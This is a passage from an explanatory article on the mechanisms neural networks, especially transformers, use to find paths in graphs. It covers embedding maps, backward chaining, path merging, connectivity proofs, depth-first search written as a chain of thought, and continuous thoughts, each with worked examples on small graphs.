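The dot product multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when they point in similar directions. In this arrangement, the positions of the embeddings themselves record the links. The paper's summary for general readers compares associative memory to a table of neighbouring countries, and geometric memory to an atlas.

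In the trained networks, a leaf's embedding was closer to that of the first place on its own arm than to those of the first places on other arms. In smaller graphs, such as a ring of 15 places, the embeddings of two places became less similar with each step between them. Similar maps appeared in transformers, Mamba and a simple network without attention.

To test whether path-finding depends on these positions, the researchers froze the embeddings at their random starting values and trained the rest of the transformer. It failed to learn the task after 50,000 passes through the data. They call this preliminary evidence, since another training run might succeed.

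### A chain of four places

The distances resemble a standard construction from graph theory. Take four places in a row, 1–2–3–4. The graph's Laplacian is the matrix $D - A$, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $D$ has each place's number of neighbours on its diagonal:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of $L$ is a list of numbers $x$ that the matrix only rescales, so that $Lx = \mu x$ for some number $\mu$, the eigenvalue. Every row of $L$ sums to zero, so a list with four equal entries is an eigenvector with $\mu = 0$. It says nothing about where the places are. The next-smallest eigenvalue is 0.59, and its eigenvector, called the Fiedler vector, is

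$$(0.65,\ 0.27,\ -0.27,\ -0.65)$$

The entries follow the order of the chain because the Fiedler vector gives linked places similar numbers while still spreading the places out. For any list $x$, the product $x^\top L x$ equals the sum of $(x_i - x_j)^2$ over all links. The Fiedler vector makes this sum as small as possible among lists whose entries add up to zero and whose squared entries add up to 1.

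If each place's embedding is just its entry in this vector, the products with place 1 are:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from place 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Product with place 1 | 0.43 | 0.18 | −0.18 | −0.43 |

The products fall with distance, even though places 1 and 4 never appear together in the list of links. But a single number per place gives only a rough map. Place 2 is one step from both place 1 and place 3, yet its products with them are 0.18 and −0.07. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) uses Fiedler vectors to recover an ordering and notes that their entries need not be evenly spaced. Further eigenvectors give each place more coordinates.

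### How links turn into distances

To see how training could produce such a map, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a network made only of embeddings. It turns the dot products $\Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v)$ into probabilities for the next place and learns from single links. This is a simple form of Node2Vec, an established method for embedding graphs.

At the start, they assume, the embeddings are random and nearly perpendicular. Each place then has its highest score with itself, and the network predicts that every place follows itself. The error lowers that score and raises the scores of real neighbours. Leaving out a correction for places with different numbers of neighbours, the first updates have the form

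$$\Phi(i) \leftarrow \Phi(i) + \eta \sum_{j \text{ linked to } i} \big(\Phi(j) - \Phi(i)\big)$$

so every embedding moves towards those of its neighbours. Suppose the four places on the chain start with perpendicular embeddings of length 1 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1. After one update, places 1 and 3 have a product of 0.01 because both have moved towards place 2. After two updates, places 1 and 4 have a positive product as well. If the same rule continued for ten updates, the products of place 1 with places 1 to 4 would be 0.38, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.13. The distances come from many small adjustments, each of which involves only linked places.

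The eigenvectors describe the same process. Each update multiplies the part of the embeddings along an eigenvector by $1 - \eta\mu$, where $\mu$ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue. After ten updates, 55% of the Fiedler part remains, compared with only 11% and 1.5% of the parts with eigenvalues 2 and 3.41.

If this rule stayed fixed, the embeddings would eventually all collapse to the same point, but in real training it changes as the predictions improve. On the small graphs in the paper, the updates along the Fiedler vector and similar eigenvectors faded to about zero while the other parts of the embeddings kept shrinking, so the map remained. Each embedding had 100 numbers, more than the number of places, but on the ring and the grid the network ended up using only two dimensions. The paper's proof of this is partial because it assumes that the eigenvectors stay the same throughout training,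 which the researchers observed but could not derive.

Deeper networks produce less orderly maps. In some, neighbours are far apart and places two steps apart are close together. The chain's last eigenvector, $(0.27, -0.65, 0.65, -0.27)$, has this zigzag pattern. The pattern helps the network avoid predicting that a place follows itself, and adding a link from each place to itself usually removed it. In a zigzag map, plain dot products may not reflect distance, though a suitable probe can still recover it.

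### One comparison instead of many steps

A traveller at place 2 who wants to reach place 4 can go next to place 1 or place 3. Their products with place 4 are −0.43 and 0.18, so the traveller picks place 3, which has the higher product. The traveller doesn't need to examine any places beyond these two neighbours.

On a path-star, the network can compare the leaf's embedding with those of the places next to the centre and choose the closest. This takes one comparison however long the arms are, whereas working backwards takes one lookup per step. Comparing embeddings also removes the obstacle Bachmann and Nagarajan described, because training no longer has to find a whole sequence of lookups before the first step improves.

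Like the two tables in *ALPINE*, this method barely counts as planning, because training has already done the work of a search. Unlike those tables, the map covers pairs that no training route connected, but its distances are approximate, so a traveller who relies on them can take a wrong turn.

It is not clear why the networks in *ALPINE* failed to infer such connections. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect the cause was training only on paths, without separate examples of links. That can't be the full explanation, because Zhong and colleagues included every road as its own example and accuracy still dropped sharply on questions that required joining routes. The direction of the links may matter more, because the roads in those experiments were one-way and the large path-stars needed links in both directions.

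### Four explanations that don't fit

It is not obvious why a network that can store the links in a table would build a map. Maps also appeared in networks trained only on links, so the path-finding task isn't needed to produce them. When the researchers then trained such a network on the first step of some paths, it briefly reached high accuracy on unseen arms before its performance deteriorated.

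Limited capacity doesn't explain the maps either. On the small graphs, the same architectures with frozen embeddings could store all the links in a single trainable matrix, so the networks had room for a lookup table of the links. The maps also appeared without weight decay or dropout, two common techniques for reducing memorisation, although both made the maps stronger.

A map is also no easier for gradient descent to find than a table. In a wide network with frozen embeddings, a complete table formed within two updates, while maps took roughly 100 to 200. The table's updates used a larger step size, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

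The remaining candidate explanation is that training favors the shorter description. A table needs about $\log_2 |V|$ bits per link, where $|V|$ is the number of places. For the ring of 15 places, the table needs 59 bits, or 117 if it stores both directions. A two-dimensional map of the ring needs about 87 bits by the paper's estimate. But maps also appeared on small graphs when training used only one direction, even though the table is shorter than the map in that case.

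These tests reject simple versions of each explanation. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open whether maps are simpler by a subtler measure of complexity, such as how flat the loss is around a solution. Their experiments also show that the outcome depends on the training settings. With large random starting embeddings and a small step size, a network stored the ring purely as a table. A larger step size or stronger weight decay restored the map. This dependence is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the geometry is fundamental to any deep sequence model trained by gradient descent, and suggests that some explanation based on the optimiser may still work.

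Nobody has yet derived which form of storage training produces in a deeper network that has room for both. The analysis of the embedding-only network can't settle this, because that network has no separate matrix to store a table. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) addresses the question with a theory of transformers with trainable embeddings, and reports support for the view that they can recall facts through structured embeddings. It is also uncertain how far the result extends to language models. The path-star networks were small or mid-sized and learned only artificial symbols, and language models have had mixed success at combining two memorised facts without writing out the intermediate step.

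## How can a network search a graph in one pass, and when does training find the method?

A network can't use a map stored in its parameters to search a graph it has never seen. If the input gives the graph's edges along with the question, the network has to build a map in its activations and find the path in the same pass. The number of layers limits how far it can search, but that limit depends heavily on what each layer does.

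Suppose nine places, numbered 0 to 8, form a chain, with a road from each place to the next. One way to check whether a traveller can get from 0 to 8 is to start at 8 and go back one road per layer, which takes eight layers.

In another method, the network keeps a list for each place of the other places it can reach. At the start, each list covers only places one road away, so 0's list contains only 1. In the first layer, the network adds 1's list to 0's, which now covers places up to two roads away. It updates every other list the same way at the same time, so 2's list now includes 3 and 4. In the second layer, it adds 2's list to 0's, which now covers places up to four roads away. In the third, it adds 4's list, which by then extends to 8.

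A third method, explained further below, triples the range in each layer. It covers three roads after one layer and nine after two. The difference grows quickly with the length of the chain:

| Roads in the chain | Layers at one road per layer | Layers with doubling | Layers with tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 7 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 7 |

Researchers have found versions of all three in trained networks, though the trained versions don't always reach these ranges.

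### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees of 16 places. In a tree, every place except the root has exactly one road coming in. The input lists the roads in random order, then the goal, which is always a dead end, and finally the root. The network writes the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the entire path right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. It can't have memorised the answers, because by the paper's count there are more than $10^{20}$ such trees.

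Each road takes up two positions in the input, one for its start and one for its end. The attention head in the first layer copies the start into the end's position, so that one position holds the whole road. It also copies the goal into the last position, where the network produces its next output. In each later layer, the query at the last position matches the road that ends at the most recently copied place, and the head copies the start of that road. Brinkmann and colleagues call these heads deduction heads and the whole procedure backward chaining.

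On the five-place road map from the first section, with D as the goal, the first layer puts D in the last position. The second layer matches the road from C to D and adds C. The third adds B, and the fourth adds A. The traveller is at A, so the next place is B. The first layer only prepares the roads, which leaves five layers for climbing. This method would therefore need nine layers for the chain of eight roads.

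The correlational evidence comes from linear probes. The researchers scored them by F1, which counts both missed and false detections and equals 1 for a perfect probe. A probe on the position of a road's end scored 0.11 at naming the complete road before the first layer and 1.00 after it. On the position of the road's start, it still scored only 0.19 after that layer, because information in this transformer flows only from earlier positions to later ones. The score for reading the goal at the position that produces the next output rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

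For a causal test, they used a method called causal scrubbing. If the explanation is right, the head in layer $\ell$ contributes only the name of the place $\ell - 1$ roads above the goal. Its output should then be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same place there, however much they differ elsewhere. The researchers swapped these outputs and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

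$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the swap, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss of a network that gives every answer the same probability. A value of 1 means the swap did not raise the loss. For paths of up to five roads, the value was close to 1 for every head. For longer paths, the explanation still accounted for most of what the first four heads do. But swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the network give wrong answers with high confidence, so on long paths those heads must do something other than what the explanation describes.

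### Several climbs at once

Some paths in these trees have more than five roads. The network handles many of them by running more climbs at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as those holding commas or names it has already copied elsewhere. The researchers call these positions register tokens. Each register starts somewhere in the tree and climbs one road per layer, as the last position does.

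Suppose the last position holds the path up from the goal G through C to B, and a register holds the path up from B through E to A. Because both paths include B, a late layer can copy the register's path into the last position, which extends the path there to A in one step.

The registers come before the goal in the input, so their starting places can't depend on the goal. Each register usually keeps the same starting place from one input to the next. For example, the register at position 36 usually starts from the place labelled 6. It uses another place if 6 is a dead end or hasn't yet appeared in the input.

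A probe could read the expected stretch from a register's activations after the fourth layer with an F1 score of 0.93. To test whether the network uses these stretches, the researchers replaced the registers' activations with those from a different tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four roads, a minimal effect on paths of five and a significant effect on longer ones. We would expect this pattern if the registers only matter when a path is too long for the main climb to finish in the available layers.

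The patching results also suggested that something besides the registers contributes on long paths. The last two layers contain a cruder rule. Each road raises the score of the place where it starts and lowers the score of the place where it ends, but roads out of the traveller's current place don't count. For a traveller at A on the five-place map, the roads from B to C and from C to D count. B gains one point, C gains one and loses one, D loses one, and E stays at zero, so B gets the highest score.

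This is nearly the same as a rule from the first section, "from a fork, take the exit that has another road beyond it", which fails when E is the goal. The network can largely avoid that failure because backward chaining finds nearby goals. When the goal is too far for the main climb to reach, a dead end next to the traveller can't be the goal, so ruling it out is always correct. The rule doesn't help when both exits continue, but this seldom happens because a long path uses most of the tree's 16 places and leaves few for side branches.

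Backward chaining in a tree is a limited kind of search, because there is only one road to follow at each step. The registers come closer to search in the usual sense, because they produce stretches of path that may or may not be useful, and the goal determines which of them the network joins to the main path up the tree. The network trained on shuffled lists, but the researchers analysed in detail only inputs that list the roads from the bottom of the tree upwards. Preliminary checks on other orders suggested similar mechanisms with different registers.

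### Merging the places within reach

In most graphs, several edges can lead into the same node, so tracing a single path back from the goal may follow the wrong edge. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on graphs of up to 41 nodes, with one-way edges and no loops. The network receives the edges, a start and a goal, and outputs only the next node on a route. It has six layers with one attention head each, and every position can attend to every other.

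The networks that learned this task use a version of the doubling method. The position for each place stores a set of places reachable from it, or a set of places that can reach it. In each layer, attention copies the set stored for a place at the edge of this set, and the position then holds the union of the two. Saparov and colleagues call this path merging. Unlike the stored tables in *ALPINE*, these sets are activations, so the method works on a new graph each time.

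To find the method, the researchers reconstructed the flow of information through the network for one input at a time:

1. In the last layer, they changed each attention proportion to zero or to the largest value in its row. They kept the links whose change lowered the score of the network's answer by more than a threshold.
2. They did the same in the earlier layers, and also kept links that affected the important links in the last layer.
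3. For each remaining link, they replaced the name of a place with one that didn't occur in the graph, or removed the information about a token's position. If this changed the match between query and key, the link depended on that piece of information.
4. Starting from the first layer, they connected the links whose information they could account for, and dropped those that didn't lead to the output.

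An input counted as explained if, for every place on the route, an unbroken series of merges carried that place's information to the final output. Path merging explained almost all of the 2,000 inputs in the trained networks. The researchers ran the same analysis on an untrained network and did not find path merging. This control is important because an analysis with several adjustable thresholds could find merges in noise. The trained networks could still be using other rules at the same time, as the paper acknowledges.

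The sets could double in size with every layer, but only if each merge joined the largest sets available. A notable share of the merges didn't, so these networks fell short of the exponential range the method allows. They had more layers than their training graphs required, so training didn't push them to use each layer efficiently.

### Which graphs teach a network to search

Whether a network learned path merging depended on how the researchers generated the training graphs. They measured the difficulty of a graph by its lookahead, the number of steps a search has to take from the start before it can identify the right exit. If $P$ is the route to the goal and $S_1, S_2, \ldots$ are the other paths out of the start, the lookahead is

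$$\min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\}$$

For example, if the goal is five steps away but every wrong exit reaches a dead end within two steps, the lookahead is 2.

In ordinary random graphs, the lookahead is usually 1 or 2 and almost never above 6. A network trained on 883 million such graphs had low accuracy on larger lookaheads, including 5, which does occur in the training data. Networks trained on path-stars with varying numbers and lengths of arms did reasonably well on harder graphs but worse on ordinary random ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan's next-token networks, which trained on far fewer examples, had failed on path-stars.

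The third kind of training graph, which the researchers call balanced, makes every lookahead equally common and removes the rules of thumb. The wrong branches are at least as long as the route to the goal, so the network can't rule them out early as dead ends. The start would then be the only place with no link coming in, so some graphs add a chain leading into it. The graphs also have extra places with random links, and some places receive many links, so the network can't rely on every place having just one link coming in. A network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds.

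*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses star graphs for a similar reason. Their arms are symmetrical, so accuracy closely reflects how many steps a network can plan internally. But on Blocksworld, the block-stacking problem from *ALPINE*, a network can score fairly well using shallow rules.

Even balanced training didn't produce a method that works at every distance. A network trained on lookaheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing larger. The inefficient merges explain this limit, since the network had learned to cover roughly the distances in its training data.

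The researchers also wrote the graphs as logic problems in English, replacing each road with a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus." Finding the next step of a proof is then the same task as finding the next place on a route. Training went much the same way, and it again became harder as the graphs grew.

### Larger graphs and larger networks

To measure that difficulty, Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on balanced graphs of increasing size. They repeated each experiment with 14 random sets of starting parameters and gave each network 236 million examples. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the training task (reached at least 99.5% accuracy) fell to almost zero.

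They then kept the graphs at 31 nodes and varied the size of the network. Larger networks reached a plateau sooner, at a loss of around 1, but size had no visible relation to the number of examples needed to get past it. The same happened with a design closer to current language models, in which each position can attend only to earlier ones.

A lack of capacity is therefore unlikely to be the problem. Networks of identical design, trained on graphs of the same size, found a solution from some starting parameters but not from others. Adding parameters doesn't seem to make the solution easier for gradient descent to find. The paper doesn't identify the cause of the plateau, but it may be the obstacle that Bachmann and Nagarajan described for long series of lookups.

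The paper concludes that increasing scale will not lead to robust search abilities, which is a stronger claim than experiments on small transformers can support. The paper is more cautious in its discussion, where it says that much larger networks might still acquire the ability, and that training on easier graphs first or reusing the same layers several times might help.

### Tripling the range

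Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a task that is easier to analyse mathematically. The network receives a table of all the two-way links in a graph and must determine, for every pair of places, whether any route connects them. This is the map-building half of a search, because the network doesn't have to produce a route and has no goal to guide it.

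They trained a two-layer transformer on a billion random graphs of 20 places, and it got nearly every new graph of the same kind entirely right. Then they tested it on graphs made of two separate chains of ten places, and on graphs made of two separate groups of ten in which every place has a link to every other in its group. The share of graphs it got entirely right dropped to nearly zero. (Separate chains also gave trouble in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*.)

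The failure could mean that two layers aren't enough for a chain of ten places. To check this, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified design, the disentangled transformer. It has attention but no other processing between layers, and each layer appends its result to the existing activations instead of adding to them. If $A$ is the adjacency matrix with an additional 1 for each place with itself, the activations start as $h_0 = [I, A]$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each layer then computes

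$$h_\ell = \left[\,h_{\ell-1},\ \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(h_{\ell-1} W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}^\top\right) h_{\ell-1}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of places, $W_\ell$ holds the layer's weights and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

The entry of $A^k$ for two places counts the walks of $k$ steps between them, where a step may stay in place. It is above zero exactly when the places are at most $k$ links apart. If the activations $h$ contain $A^m$ and $W_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the product $h h^\top$ contains $A^m A^m = A^{2m}$, and multiplying by $h$ again gives $A^{3m}$. The first layer therefore turns $A$ into $A^3$, and the second turns $A^3$ into $A^9$.

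If the eight roads in the chain are now two-way, the list at 0 starts with 0 and 1, and the list at 2 starts with 1, 2 and 3. Both contain 1, so attention connects the two places, and 0 receives the list at 2. After this first layer, the list at 0 covers 0 to 3, and the list at 6 covers 3 to 8. Both contain 3, so in the second layer 0 receives the list at 6 and covers the whole chain.

Each layer thus extends the range twice, first by finding a place whose list overlaps and then by copying that list. This relies on the roads being two-way. If they were one-way, two places could both lead to a third without either leading to the other.

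An $L$-layer disentangled transformer can therefore answer correctly on every graph with a diameter of up to $3^L$. The diameter is the largest distance between any two connected places. Ye and colleagues also prove that no choice of non-negative weights can do better, provided that the graph has enough places. The proof distinguishes two cases:

- Some layer connects two places that have no route between them. Such an error depends on only a few links, so one can build a graph that keeps those links and has a chain of $3^L + 1$ roads elsewhere. The network gives a wrong answer on that graph.
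- No layer ever makes this error. In that case, information can spread at most three times as far with each layer, and the network misses any pair that is $3^L + 1$ links apart.

Both results hold only for the simplified design, and the upper limit also assumes that the weights are not negative. But trained networks matched both results closely even without this constraint. Disentangled transformers were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 links apart with two layers and up to 27 with three, but were unreliable at greater distances. An ordinary two-layer transformer also reached its limit at 9 links.

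The two ends of a ten-place chain are nine links apart, just within the range of two layers. The transformer that failed on the two chains could have represented a correct method, so its failure must be due to its training.

### Why long graphs teach a shortcut

Suppose that the weights treat all places alike, so that renaming the places doesn't change the computation. Ye and colleagues prove that non-negative weights in the simplified design then split into two parts. In a one-layer network, the attention score between places $i$ and $k$ contains a term of the form

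$$s_{ik} = a\,c_{ik} + b\,d_i d_k$$

Here $c_{ik}$ is the number of places that appear on both lists, and $d_i$ and $d_k$ are the lengths of the lists. Each length is the place's number of links (its degree) plus one. The part with $a$ carries out the matrix method. The part with $b$ connects places that have many links, whether or not they share neighbours.

In a random graph, well-connected places usually belong to the same large group, so the degree rule is often right. On two separate groups of ten, every list has ten entries, so $d_i d_k$ is 100 for every pair, whether or not a route connects them. The number of shared places does distinguish connected pairs from unconnected ones, since it is 10 within a group and 0 across groups. On two chains, every place except the ends has a list of three, so the product for any two of these places is 9, whether they are on the same chain or different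 ones.

Whether $b$ grows depends on the slope of the average loss:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{R}}{\partial b} = \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\text{unconnected } i,j} D_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{\text{connected } i,j} \frac{1-\phi_{ij}}{\phi_{ij}}\, D_{ij}\right]$$

$D_{ij}$ is how much raising $b$ raises the output for the pair, $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability the network assigns to the pair being connected, $\alpha$ is a positive constant, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training graphs. Unconnected pairs therefore push $b$ down and connected pairs push it up.

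A connected pair has a stronger effect on training when the network gives it a lower probability. The factor $(1-\phi)/\phi$ is 9 at a probability of 0.1 but only 0.11 at 0.9. Early in training, most connected pairs have low probabilities, so both $a$ and $b$ grow. Later, once the matrix method handles the nearby pairs, their effect weakens and the unconnected pairs start to reduce $b$.

This doesn't work for connected pairs that are more than $3^L$ links apart. The matrix method adds nothing to their score, however large $a$ becomes. Their probability stays near zero as long as $b$ is zero, and at a probability of 0.01 the factor is 99. If all places in the graph are connected, there are no unconnected pairs to offset this effect. Training on a connected graph with pairs beyond the network's range therefore strengthens the degree rule, and the rule survives if the training data contains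 enough of these graphs.

The proof about training relies on further assumptions, including a convenient substitute for the usual loss and a version of gradient descent that resets negative weights to zero. It also assumes that the unconnected pairs outweigh the connected ones on average. Under this condition, training can only settle where $b$ is zero. The theorem doesn't show that removing long graphs is enough to meet this condition, so that part of the argument depends on experiments.

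In one experiment, the researchers trained a one-layer disentangled transformer on graphs of eight nodes without forcing its weights to split into a matrix part and a degree part. The weights came close to the predicted form anyway. Both parts grew during roughly the first 200 of 10,000 steps, and then the degree part shrank. When the researchers trained the model only on graphs with a diameter of at most 3, the matrix part made up nearly 100% of the weights' squared size.

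### Filtering the training graphs

The analysis suggests removing training graphs that are too long for the network. Ye and colleagues repeated their original experiment with an ordinary two-layer transformer, but trained it only on graphs with a diameter of at most 9. This network generalised to the two separate chains, where the one trained on all graphs had failed, and did better on the two fully linked groups. The theorems don't cover this design, so the result is good evidence that the explanation applies beyond the simplified version.

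The filter doesn't have to be perfect. A small share of pairs beyond the range did no harm in the simplified networks, which still got every pair of chains right as long as the matrix part made up more than about 90% of the weights.

Removing too many graphs from the training data causes problems. A one-layer network has a range of 3, but when the researchers trained it only on graphs with a diameter of at most 2, it failed to generalise to longer chains. When they allowed diameters of up to 4, it began to rely on node degrees. It did best with a limit of 3, because the training graphs then included the longest distances it can handle but nothing longer.

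This may also explain why deeper networks didn't solve the original problem. When the researchers added layers without filtering the graphs, all those transformers also failed on the new kinds of graph. In theory, even three layers could cover these graphs, because their range is 27 and a graph with 20 places can't have a diameter above 19. But such a network lacks examples near its own limit. The path-merging networks showed a similar pattern, failing beyond a lookahead of 14 after training on lookaheads up to 12. Extra layers increase the distance a network could cover, but in these experiments the networks learned to cover only about the distance their training examples required.

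## What changes when the network can work in many steps?

A network can search further than its layers allow in one pass if it writes down intermediate results. A language model produces text one token at a time, running a forward pass for each token on the input plus everything it has written so far. The steps it writes before its answer are called a chain of thought.

A network that traces back one road per layer needs eight layers to cover the previous section's chain of eight roads in one pass. A one-layer network can cover it in eight passes by writing 7, then 6, and so on down to 0. Each pass repeats the same lookup with the same weights, so the network has to learn the lookup only once. It can then cover a longer chain by writing more numbers.

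The drawback is that only the written token passes from the top layer back to the bottom one. On a map of five places, the name of one place carries at most 2.3 bits. If the top layer has also found a second promising exit, the network must write that down too or work it out again later.

### Tracing a path back and reversing it

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* that training can find such a procedure. They used the tree puzzle that Brinkmann and colleagues had studied in a six-layer network, but their network is a single attention layer. Each entry of its input holds both the start and the end of a road.

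In the easier task, the network writes the path from the goal up to the root. At each step, it has to find the road that ends at the current place and output that road's start. Its attention scores come from a table with one entry for every pair of places, all zero when training begins. Gradient descent raises the diagonal entries and leaves the others small, so each place comes to match only itself. This rule works on any tree because it doesn't depend on where the roads lead.

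In the harder task, the network's output must end with the path from the root to the goal, so the network first writes the path from the goal back to the root and then reverses it. The five-place map is a tree with A as its root. If the goal is D, the network writes six pairs: D–C, C–B, B–A, A–B, B–C, C–D.

This takes two attention heads. The first finds the next pair by looking up roads in the input during the backward half, and by looking up pairs already written and swapping their order during the forward half. For example, after A–B in the forward half, the current place is B, so the head finds the earlier pair C–B and writes B–C. The second head outputs a marker for the current half. When the path reaches A, this head matches the input entry that labels A as the root and switches the marker to "forward", which makes the first head look up written pairs instead of roads.

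Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent trains the two heads into these roles, starting from zero weights. The proof assumes that the training trees are perfect binary trees of the same depth and that the training data give the correct pair at every step. The guarantee extends to trees of other shapes, but the error bound is looser for larger trees. In experiments, the error also fell towards zero on 1,024 random trees in which each place had up to three branches.

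As on the path-star puzzle, writing the path backwards gives every lookup its own training signal. But each node in a tree has only one parent, so the network never has to choose between branches or recover from a wrong choice.

### Backing out of dead ends

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied graphs with branches, loops and dead ends. Their network writes out a depth-first search, including every step back. They first choose the weights of a two-layer network by hand. Its first layer copies each token into the next position, so that a single position holds a whole road or a whole move. The second layer has two heads:

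- The forward head adds a score of $c_1$ to every place that a road from the current place leads to, and subtracts the same amount from places already visited.
- The backtracking head adds a smaller score, $c_2$, to the place from which the search first entered the current one. Side trips that have already returned cancel out.

Negative totals from either head become zero. Suppose $c_1 = 2$, $c_2 = 1$, the goal is D, and the search happens to try E first:

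| Written so far | Scores above zero | Next place |
|---|---|---|
| A | B: 2, E: 2 | E |
| A, E | A: 1 | A |
| A, E, A | B: 2 | B |
| A, E, A, B | C: 2, A: 1 | C |
| A, E, A, B, C | D: 2, B: 1 | D |

The written text replaces the list of visited places that an ordinary program would keep in memory.

The network needs two layers here because the start and end of each road are separate tokens. Ma and Sojoudi prove that on graphs with many roads, a single layer needs a size (heads times width times numerical precision) of order $N^2$ for $N$ places, while two layers of order $N \log N$ each are enough. This doesn't contradict the one-layer result for trees, because that network receives each road as a single entry and doesn't have to join its two ends.

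The proof about training covers less than the construction. The first layer is fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the weights that determine where the second layer's heads attend. All training examples use the same graph with the places renamed, a short chain leading to a hub surrounded by dead ends. In each example, the search enters and leaves each dead end in turn, then starts back along the chain. The network is therefore trained on demonstrations of backtracking and doesn't have to discover it.

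During training, the forward head's scores grow at twice the logarithmic rate of the backtracking head's, so an unvisited exit eventually scores higher than the way back. Ma and Sojoudi prove that the network's moves then become valid on every directed graph with the same number of places. They tested this on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs of 16 places. One kind of state, in which a road leads from the current place back to the one the search came from, took about 500 times as long to learn as the rest. In these states, both heads can add to the previous place's score. If the starting weights are all exactly equal, the backtracking head may never become active.

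### Looking ahead before each move

The two-layer network uses the goal only to know when to stop. At a fork, it treats all unvisited exits alike. Ma and Sojoudi show that extra layers can check whether the goal is near. With $k$ layers, where $k$ is at least 3, the look-ahead horizon is

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

The network chooses an unvisited exit if the goal is at most $L - 1$ steps beyond it. If no exit qualifies, it continues the ordinary depth-first search. The horizon is 2 with three layers, 3 with four, 9 with six and 129 with ten.

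On the five-place map, D is two steps beyond B. Suppose the network tries E before B by default. With three layers it goes to E and has to come back, while with four layers it goes straight to B.

Each extra layer doubles the distance that the network checks, much as in the path merging that Saparov and colleagues found in trained networks. But this result relies on weights chosen by hand, and the training proof covers only the two-layer version. Checking farther also doesn't guarantee a proportionally shorter search, because the network takes the first exit within range, which may not be the closest to the goal, and the check doesn't help while the goal is out of range.

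### Feeding back a vector

A network that feeds back a list of numbers instead of a word doesn't have to commit to one branch. Normally, the activations at the end of a pass determine the probabilities of the next token, the network selects one, and the next pass receives that token's embedding. With a continuous thought, the network skips the selection and feeds the activations directly into the next pass. A training method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", introduced this in 2024.

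Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, constructed a two-layer transformer that uses such a vector for breadth-first search. If $V_c$ is the set of places within $c$ steps of the start and $u_v$ is the embedding of place $v$, then the $c$-th thought is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

The first layer gathers the start and end of each road into one position. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every road that starts at a place it contains and adds the places where those roads end. The rest of the layer removes noise and makes the weights equal again.

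Suppose the five-place map also has a sixth place, F, that no road leads to, and the question is whether D or F is reachable from A. The thoughts hold these weights:

| Thought | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

After three thoughts D has a positive weight and F doesn't, so the network answers D. The dead end at E adds no steps, because the network follows both branches at once. However, the task is only to identify which place is reachable. A single thought doesn't contain the route, because it doesn't record which road led where.

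In general, the number of thoughts needed is the diameter of the graph. For written steps and a fixed number of layers, Zhu and colleagues compare this with the best bound known in 2025, which was of order $n^2$ for $n$ places. That bound says how many steps are enough, and they leave open whether fewer would do. (Gu and Fu (2026), in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*, cite it as a lower bound, which it isn't.)

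The depth-first network of Ma and Sojoudi makes the gap much smaller. A depth-first search moves forward into each place other than the start at most once and backs out of it at most once, so on a graph with $n$ places it writes at most $2(n-1)$ moves. With 1,000 places and a diameter of 10, that is at most 1,998 moves, compared with 10 continuous thoughts and an earlier bound on the order of one million. Both constructions need embeddings whose width grows with the number of places.

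Zhu and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on questions that take three or four steps to solve. Networks with continuous thoughts were almost always right, while those with written steps, or no steps at all, got about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a 12-layer network with written steps reached only 83%. The written examples contained only the correct path, with no wrong turns or backtracking, so these results don't show that written search fails.

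The trained networks resembled the construction, with some differences. When they produced the second thought, the average attention score was 0.71 for roads from places already reached and 0.03 for other roads. It was 1.00 for roads from the most recently reached places and 1.72 for roads on the correct path. The networks were therefore still following several routes but already gave the correct one the most attention.

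### Why training keeps several branches

*Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified second layer with one trainable number, $\mu$, to explain why training on a single correct path produces a vector that holds several. This number sets how strongly the current thought adds the places its roads lead to. When $\mu$ is zero, the roads have no effect. When it is very large, almost all the probability goes to whichever place has the most roads coming in from the current set.

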